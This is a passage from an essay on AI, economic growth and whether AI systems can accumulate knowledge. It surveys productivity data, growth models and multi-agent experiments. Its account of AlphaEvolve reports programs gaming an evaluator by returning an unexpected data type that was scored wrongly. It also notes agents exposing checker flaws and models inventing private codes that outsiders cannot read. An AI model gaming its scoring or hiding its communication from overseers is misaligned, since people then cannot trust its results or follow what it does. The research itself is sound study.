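| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1% |

Output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). A single quarter is weak evidence of a trend, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1 percent. The new data raised the average since 2019 to 2.2 percent. AI may have contributed to the recovery, but so may pandemic disruption and ordinary investment. Productivity growth has only returned to its post-war average, which is some evidence against a large effect from AI so far.

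It is weaker evidence about the future, because partial automation shouldn't produce a growth explosion on either view. A computer that does arithmetic a billion times faster than a person speeds up a step that already took almost no time. In *The Great Inflection* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether partial automation adequately explains why growth hadn't accelerated. Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, pointed out that the computing power used to train AI had risen 100-million-fold in a decade without any acceleration in growth. He added that machines had replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human computers during a century of steady growth.

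Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, replied that earlier machines each replaced a small piece of production, and firms had to reorganise at great expense to use them. An AI able to do everything a person can do could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine, whereas developers can make AI more capable partly by adding computers. This is a reasonable explanation of why the past might be a poor guide, but it also means that growth statistics might not confirm it until most of the automation had happened.

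Labour's share of income might change sooner. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, it eventually falls to zero if machines take over every task and rises to 100 percent if some tasks always need people. In American business outside farming, the share fell to about 53 percent in 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. That is consistent with machines taking over tasks quickly, but the decline began well before modern AI, and higher profits would also lower labour's share.

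### Mathematics and the laboratory

If thinking is the main constraint anywhere, it should be in mathematics, which needs no patients, telescopes or building permits. In 2026 AI solved or helped to solve several major problems in the field. According to The Decoder, an internal OpenAI model in May disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. In November AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

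Able mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades with much the same published literature, so the models seem to have succeeded through more or better thinking. This may be the best recent evidence that cognitive capacity can drive progress by itself. The models still needed accumulated knowledge, because they had learned from existing mathematics. It is also hard to tell how much of their success came from better reasoning and how much from the number of attempts that computers can make.

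Mathematics also has the advantage that answers can be easy to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but would have been very unlikely to be found by brute force. Proof-checking software confirmed a formal version of the invariant subspace result. But in medicine, a correct idea about a drug may look no better than an incorrect one until someone runs a trial.

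Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when earlier stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) attributes a similar argument to the economist Benjamin Jones.

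In a 40-hour week, saving seven hours leaves about 21 percent more time for everything else. If AI doubled the number of hypotheses, that extra time would not be enough to keep up with testing. But a growing backlog doesn't necessarily mean slower science. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a year may learn more by testing the best ten of a thousand than by testing the only ten it has, if a person or machine can tell which are best. The survey also relies on scientists' own impressions, and many of their fields already had more ideas than anyone could test.

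### Could machines remove the other constraints?

Clancy and Besiroglu debated whether AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do now would cause explosive growth. They defined this as output per person growing at least ten times as fast as its average over the past century, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent, and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

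Clancy expects "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots may be hard to build, and an AI may learn a job that nobody has written down no faster than a human apprentice would. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress. People may want human teachers, musicians and judges. Regulators have to approve new drugs and buildings. Some of the extra thinking would also go into contests that produce nothing, such as rival advertising campaigns. Clancy doesn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but he thinks they would add up. He also thinks the products of the industries AI improved most would become cheap, so those industries would make up little of the economy.

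Besiroglu answers that researchers could run many experiments at once, design them better and replace some of them with simulations. A company might launch dozens of different rockets together rather than one a year. How well this works depends on how much the design of each test depends on the result of the last. Suppose a rocket takes ten rounds of testing, one a year, and each result points to one of two possible next designs. A company that builds both in advance can do two rounds a year and finish in five years, using 15 rockets rather than 10. To finish in one year, it would have to build every design that might be needed, which takes 1,023 rockets. Parallel testing can therefore save a good deal of time with few extra tests, but removing the last few years takes a great many more. It also can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for ten years, though a good simulation might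 make the trial unnecessary.

He also expects investors to concentrate on whatever holds growth back, because that is where the profits will be. Clancy agrees but says this has always been true. Rising wages have long encouraged firms to automate, and research spending has grown, yet growth has not accelerated.

Besiroglu argues that output could still rise ten- to a hundredfold even if AI could never do a quarter of all tasks. The size of the increase depends heavily on σ. If everyone moved to the remaining quarter, output could reach at most 16 times its current level with σ at 0.5, but only 7 times at Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3. A hundredfold increase would need a σ of about 0.7. Davidson and colleagues find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. Their model avoids this ceiling because the share of tasks that need humans keeps shrinking.

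Whether that share keeps shrinking depends largely on robots. Jones and Tonetti think people will probably still do some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten class or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones notes that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after the races that launched the field. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that machines will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, and that growth will be at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post objects that Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effect of general-purpose AI. That is a fair criticism of the slow simulation, but the forecast for robots relies mainly on progress in cognitive tasks, and the post simply asserts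 that the same trend will hold for physical ones.

Clancy has a more general reason for doubt. If economic models could reliably forecast such a transformed world, reasoning would have to be very powerful, and machines with much more of it could probably change the world quickly. If people can't reason that far ahead, machines that reason better may also achieve less than expected. He leans towards the second possibility. However, machines could also make progress by experimenting, without foreseeing very much.

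Even if machines could do every human task, including physical work and experiments, nobody could build more of some inputs, such as land and minerals. Ege Erdil and Besiroglu considered this case in a 2023 paper, which the Foundation for American Innovation summarises critically. Here α is the weight in production of everything an economy can build, including AI workers. Increasing all of these inputs by 1 percent raises output by α percent directly. The extra research adds another 0.32 percent, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate of how hard ideas are to find. If α is above 0.68, output therefore rises by more than 1 percent, which allows a still larger increase in these inputs, and growth accelerates. Land and other natural resources have a weight of perhaps one tenth today, so α would be about 0.9.

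The Foundation for American Innovation objects that someone has to want all this output, and that even very rich people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. This objection seems weak for the first few decades, since GDP also includes new factories, power stations and laboratories. A more serious problem is that the calculation keeps α constant, which assumes that σ is 1. If σ is lower, land and minerals take a larger share of income as everything else becomes plentiful. With σ at 0.5 and a starting share of one tenth, their share would pass 0.32 once output was a little over three times today's, and growth would stop accelerating unless new technology allowed more to be produced from the same land and minerals.

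## Whether machines can accumulate knowledge as societies do

Growth models in which machines do the research assume that each discovery is added to the stock of technology, where later machines can use it. Human societies do this imperfectly. The Polar Inuit, for example, lost the kayak when the people who could make it died. If AI systems also lose most of what they discover, or can only rearrange what people already knew, they would still help human researchers but could not sustain growth on their own.

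### Inheriting and adding

Cumulative culture needs variation, selection and retention, and each generation has to inherit what the last one kept. AI developers have some way of supplying all four. (A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned.)

| What accumulation needs | In human societies | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Children learn from adults for years | Training on human text; copying a finished model's weights |
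| Variation | Experiments and copying mistakes | Random sampling, so that one model gives many different answers |
| Selection | Copying successful people | Automatic checks, or judgements by other models |
| Retention | Memory, teaching and writing | Shared files that later models read; retraining on the best results |

Machines are already very good at inheriting knowledge. A model's weights can be copied perfectly in minutes, whereas a person needs two decades to become an engineer. But copying adds no new knowledge. For machines to accumulate knowledge, one of them has to discover something it did not inherit, and others have to build on that discovery.

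How well a machine learns existing knowledge may even be a poor guide to how well it can add to it. People have spent centuries rewriting calculus until ordinary students could learn it. A model trained on the result may reach the edge of human knowledge quickly, then slow down because nobody has done the same work for what lies beyond. The mathematical results of 2026 show that models don't simply stop at that edge, at least where answers are easy to check. They are weaker evidence of how fast machines would progress if they had mainly one another's results to build on.

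### A society of small models

Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a society of four language models, called POLIS, and tested which parts of it mattered. The models were small, with one to four billion parameters each. They went through this cycle repeatedly:

1. The system generates problems of about the right difficulty for the group.
2. Each model solves them independently, and all the others check its solutions. One objection is enough to discard a solution.
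3. The models rank the surviving solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
4. Once 1,024 verified solutions have built up, the models retrain on them.

Average scores on four tests, mostly of mathematics, rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points, depending on the model. The best method in which a model improved by itself gained 2.9 to 6.5 points less, so about two thirds of the gain did not require a society. Zhuang also removed one part of the system at a time.

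| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 54.8 |
| No shared memory | 49.6 |
| No ranking for quality | 47.8 |
| No retraining | 45.5 |
| The four models before they began | 41.5 |
| No checking | 37.8 |

Without checking, the models ended up worse than they started, presumably because they learned from one another's mistakes. In this experiment, at least, selection mattered more than any other factor.

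POLIS adds little new knowledge, since larger models and people could already do this mathematics. Agreement is also an imperfect test of truth, because models that share a misconception will approve each other's errors. This may partly explain why a mixed group improved faster than groups of similarly sized models.

### What one agent can pass to the next

Many AI agents' weights stay fixed as they work, and an agent that runs out of room for its history leaves a summary for its successor. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much of what an agent learns survives this handover, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that knows nothing about a game usually fails, while one that reads a 300-character statement of the rules nearly always succeeds.

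Liu tested six models in two setups. In one, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one life each, and each left a 300-character note for the next. All six models learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent in the chain got about as far as the single agent had after four lives.

The controls show that most of the loss came from summarising summaries. On the games with the largest losses, a new agent that could read the complete record of earlier lives did about as well as the agent that had lived them. When notes were still limited to 300 characters but their writers could consult the full record, the two strongest models recovered 70 and 82 percent of the loss. A rule that takes several lives to work out gets lost because no single writer in the chain has seen enough to know which observations matter.

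Liu cites a comparable experiment with people, though with different games, in which chains of players learned about as fast as individuals did. The remedy that worked for the machines was to read a predecessor's whole record, which a machine can do if the record isn't too long. People rarely have that option, because an apprentice cannot replay a master's forty years of work.

*GLOSSOGEN* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) found that languages can pass between models too. One agent described the symptoms of a fictional alien, another looked up the treatment, and every character they sent used up time. When the agents had a tight time limit and could discuss previous rounds, strong models invented codes. In one run, they shortened an instruction that takes 60 characters in clipped English to "@L12gA".

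After 14 rounds, the researchers replaced the first agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of messages but none of the discussions in which the original pair had agreed what the codes meant. Newcomers did better the more rounds they had seen. As a control, the original pair continued for the same 11 rounds without further discussion. In one run, the newcomer's team succeeded in 97 percent of rounds, compared with 85 percent for the original pair, but in another, success fell from 94 percent to 55 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, a weaker model that never invented a code, could partly learn one that a stronger model had made.

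Stengel-Eskin and colleagues conclude that current models have the foundations for cumulative cultural evolution. Their experiment shows inheritance and variation, and it suggests that a few inventive models could be enough for a larger population. But accumulation would require a code to improve as it passed through many users. Each code in the experiment passed to only one newcomer, and nobody tested whether newcomers improved it.

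*TerraLingua* (2026) follows many generations instead. Twenty agents start on a grid where they have to find food. They can reproduce, and none lives longer than 100 time steps. They can write notes that outlast them, which later agents can read, edit or destroy. The researchers ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the main version, notes grew out of earlier notes, and the longest lines of descent averaged 175 steps. One family of notes began with greetings and offers to cooperate and grew into a detailed plan for sharing energy.

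The most informative control let agents write notes but not read them. Lines of descent among the notes were shallow, as expected, and the notes were simpler. Yet these populations survived longer, for an average of 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 in the main version, so the accumulated notes did not help the population survive. TerraLingua suggests that the agents lived longer because they had less to think about. In every version, another language model gave most notes a score of zero for novelty. TerraLingua is therefore clearer evidence that agents can accumulate writing than that they can accumulate useful knowledge.

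Experiments that select the most successful agents need a comparison group in which survival is random. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a game of giving for ten generations. The more successful half survived each time and advised the newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell with GPT-4o and showed no reliable increase with Gemini 1.5. Newcomers might have drifted in these directions even without selection.

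### Letting a checker choose

Machines have added most clearly to human knowledge where a program can score their attempts. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies variation and selection to computer code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a process in which a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. A language model proposes changes to programs from a database, the evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and only the best correct ones go into the database. The system can stop one early success from taking over by keeping separate populations of programs, much like the partly separated groups that found better medicines in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

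In mathematics, the evolving programs are often methods of searching for answers rather than answers themselves. Each method gets a fixed amount of time and is scored by the best result it finds (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). A language model that takes a lot of computation to run thus designs a search that a computer can run many times with little computation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports new discoveries on open problems and algorithms that Google now uses in its own infrastructure. AlphaEvolve has also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on (*Agentic System for Harder Problems*), so some of its improvements help to make its successors.

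People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out how to express what they wanted. Some programs got higher scores without being any better, for example by returning an unexpected type of data that the evaluator scored wrongly. Selection improves whatever the evaluator measures, so someone has to notice when that no longer matches the goal.

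AlphaEvolve keeps its database within a single run, but other projects let many agents share results. *AgentRxiv* (2025) proposed a server where automated laboratories could post papers and read one another's, because existing systems seldom built on each other's findings. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public site with 15 mathematical problems, an automatic checker for each, and a forum. Agents belonging to different people can download the best solution so far and try to improve it. Within about two months, they had set records on 11 of the problems.

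Their best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one without overlapping. In 11 dimensions the record had stood at 582 for about forty years. Recent work raised it to 592, and AlphaEvolve then raised it to 593. On EinsteinArena one agent posted an arrangement of 594 spheres that still overlapped slightly. Another agent found a better way to measure this error and reduced it almost to zero. It then found that certain quantities were nearly whole numbers, and rounding them made the arrangement exactly valid. The researchers had agents extend this work, and the agents reached 604.

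This is accumulation in a fairly strict sense, because each step used a machine's earlier discovery and the result was new to everyone. But people chose the problems and had to keep strengthening the checkers as agents exposed flaws in them. Bianchi and colleagues also didn't compare the agents with a single agent using the same amount of computing.

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) compares a lone agent with a team of agents that shared its results and failures. The team took 34 experiments to improve the training of a small language model as much as the lone agent did in 65. Starting from a program the team had already improved, the team found seven further improvements, while the lone agent found none in 100 experiments. The comparison controlled only for the number of experiments, and a team that debates every proposal probably does more thinking per experiment. Its advantage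 may come partly from that extra thought and partly from the knowledge it inherited.

*Agora* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) provides a longer record. Over nearly 12 days, 13 agents tried to set the weights of a new language model using only the weights of 141 existing ones, with no training. Nobody assigned them tasks. They posted 1,703 contributions and closed 62 percent of the gap between a random start and GPT-2, a trained model. The best method's ancestry included 145 earlier contributions from 15 accounts. Zhang and colleagues say that only a matched comparison could measure how much the sharing helped.

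### Lost mistakes and chance meetings

In an interview with Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich says he thinks AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, though he has no strong opinions about how far it will go. But he worries that machines might lose several things that human innovation depends on.

One is error, because many innovations began when somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. Patel replied that people had been complaining about language models because they make things up, and that hallucination might not be so different from creativity. Henrich conceded that there might be a way to harness it. POLIS and AlphaEvolve do something like this by generating many flawed attempts and discarding most of them. Machines seem likely to make plenty of errors, but they may not have enough good ways to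 tell which ones are improvements.

Henrich also values chance meetings. In Silicon Valley, companies are more likely to cite each other's patents when their staff go to the same coffee shops. Patel thought machines could do better because they could, in effect, meet everybody at once, but this isn't clearly an advantage. *TerraLingua* cites work in which groups of language models, like groups of people, innovated most when only partly connected. If every agent reads the same record and thinks the same way, they may all have the same idea next.

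Something like this happened in Agora, where search stayed concentrated for five days, until the researchers added displays of neglected lines of work and told eight of the agents to read them first. Within a day, agents had begun exploring a part of the model that the group had ignored. Sameness is a real problem and fairly easy to reduce, but in this case people noticed and fixed it.

Henrich's other worries are harder to test in two weeks. Wars, pandemics and bad weather keep giving human societies new problems, and a uniform system without such shocks might stagnate. Copying can also be too faithful, since a firm's way of working may fail ten years later when conditions have changed. He accepted that keeping many different versions would help. He also pointed out that some of the most important innovations were institutions that help people cooperate, and he doubted that an AI would have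 thought of the medieval church's changes to the family. But no person planned the economic effects of those changes either. On Henrich's own account, they came from cultural evolution, through selection among societies over centuries. A population of machines might develop useful institutions in the same way if it could try many and tell which worked, though judging an institution is much harder than checking an arrangement of spheres.

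### Training on their own output

Patel and Henrich also briefly discussed the supply of training data. If models eventually learn mostly from text that other models wrote, their mistakes might build up. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023. They trained a small language model on ordinary text, trained the next one on its output, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, and the text later turned into nonsense.

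A much simpler model shows why. Suppose a model consists only of the average height of 100 people and the variance, a measure of how much their heights differ. It generates 100 new heights, and the next model is calculated from those alone. With the standard formula, a sample of 100 understates the variance by 1 percent on average. After 100 generations, the expected variance is about 37 percent of the original (0.99^100). Very tall and very short heights disappear first because few samples contain them.

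The result depended on discarding the earlier data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues then studied what happens when each generation adds its output to all the earlier data. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, while keeping all of it limits the error to about 1.64 times its first value, however many generations follow. Keeping the data had similar benefits in small language models.

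The remedy resembles Liu's advice to write each summary from the original record. Preserving old data prevents decline but doesn't produce progress. Progress requires some form of selection, so that the new data contains something better than the old. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues found in 2024 that even an imperfect checker could prevent collapse if it removed enough bad output. Model collapse is therefore a serious danger for machines that learn indiscriminately from one another, but a much smaller one in mathematics or programming, where they can test what they keep. It could still be a problem in history or politics, where no such test exists.

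### Libraries and contributors

A more basic doubt is whether these systems are like members of a society at all. In 2025 Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in *Science* that large models are cultural and social technologies, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. Such technologies help people use information that other people have gathered, so on this view it is a mistake to expect a language model to become an independent inventor.

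Gopnik, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy tested the idea by asking children, adults and models what to use to draw a circle without a compass. The children and adults usually chose a teapot with a round base. The models were more likely to choose a ruler, which people often mention alongside compasses but which doesn't help draw a circle. The models' answers seemed to reflect what people say about tools more than what tools can do.

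Those models date from 2023 and were far weaker than today's. The records on EinsteinArena were new results, so models can do more than pass on what people have already found. They could still be cultural technologies, because some cultural technologies create new information. A market produces prices that no buyer or seller knew beforehand, but it does so for their purposes and stops when they leave. Nearly every machine discovery so far has likewise depended on people who wanted the answer and had usually written the question.

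### Whether the human leap could happen again

In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope argues against using human history to predict that machines able to accumulate knowledge might suddenly advance as humans did. He attributes the human leap to culture, which gave each generation a second way, alongside genes, to pass information to the next.

Pope estimates that culture moves about 100,000 times as fast as genes, even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn reaches their successors. The estimate assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, or about 1.2 billion times per generation, while evolution makes one update. On this account, human progress sped up without any sudden improvement in the brain, because people began to pass on more of what they learned, nearly all of which had previously been lost with each generation.

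AI developers don't waste learning on that scale, because they put most of their computing into training one large model. New models usually start from scratch, but each uses far more computing than the last. If every model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier models together used about a ninth as much as the newest, so perfect reuse of their training would be equivalent to about 11 percent more computing. Pope concludes that machines already have the means of passing on knowledge that humans had to discover, so they can't get the same jump from acquiring it.

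He does not rule out fast progress. AI could speed up AI research, as METR's measurements suggest it has begun to do, or it could collect its own new data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, and thinks developers could study both with current systems instead of reasoning from evolution.

The argument is persuasive about training but less so about what happens afterwards. An agent with fixed weights that works on a problem for a week is more like an animal without culture, since its notes may be all that remains. In Liu's games, the notes failed to convey 19 to 48 percent of what models gained from their own experience. Knowledge does pass between machine generations, but some is still lost. If developers could merge what millions of copies learn at work into one model, they would have a somewhat new way to pass knowledge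 on. If running the models takes about as much computing as training them, capturing all that experience would be more like doubling the training than multiplying it by 100,000, though it might include facts that no training text contains.

Patel argues for a further leap on different grounds. Machines might copy everything an expert knows, share it without putting it into words, and multiply almost at will. An unusually effective firm, such as SpaceX in its best years, could be copied a thousand times without losing what made it work.

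Henrich's formula for skill in a copying population gives some idea of how much machines could gain from perfect copying. When learners typically fall 7 points short of the person they copy and b, the spread of their results, is 1, the average skill of a thousand people rises by 0.48 points per generation. Machines could copy the best performer perfectly and then vary the copies deliberately, which would reduce the shortfall to zero and leave b at 1. The average skill of a thousand machines would then rise by 7.48 points per generation, about 15 times as much, and their generations might last hours. The critical population, the smallest that can maintain a skill, would fall below one, so a skill would survive as long as a single copy did.

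Under the formula, this advantage is limited, because each doubling of the population still adds only 0.69 points. Going from a thousand machines to a million would therefore not quite double their progress. Learners also have to recognise the best performer, because if they choose badly, they will copy the wrong example just as perfectly.

Pope and Patel can therefore both be right. There may be no reason to expect the human leap to repeat, but good reason to expect machine culture to be faster than ours wherever results are easy to judge. Faster copying would help much less where judging results takes years.

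### What would count as doing it alone

Machines would be sustaining the process without human input if they met four conditions.

- They choose which problems are worth solving.
- They build their own checkers, and repair them when a high score stops meaning a good result.
- Their later discoveries depend on their earlier ones.
- New results keep coming long after people stop supplying text, problems and corrections.

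The agents on EinsteinArena and Agora appear to meet the third condition over weeks or months. But people chose the problems in both projects, and Bianchi and colleagues' repairs to the checkers show that the second condition is harder to meet than it sounds. POLIS comes closer in one respect, since it generates its own problems and its models check one another, but its designer set the rules and it worked within known mathematics. None of these experiments has tested the fourth condition.

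Mathematics is the obvious place to test whether machines can accumulate knowledge. Researchers could give two groups of identical models the same computing power and the same library of human mathematics, then let them work alone for a year. One group would keep and build on its own proofs, while the other would start every project from the original library. If the first group kept producing important new theorems while the second slowed down, accumulation would be driving the first group's progress. Researchers could also delete one of the first group's early theorems and see whether fresh copies of the models could still reach the later ones.

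Even a clear success would depend on human judgment, because models can write trivial theorems forever. Mathematicians would have to decide afterwards whether the results were important, without telling the machines their verdict. Outside mathematics, the machines would also have to run physical experiments and eventually maintain the power stations and chip factories they depend on.
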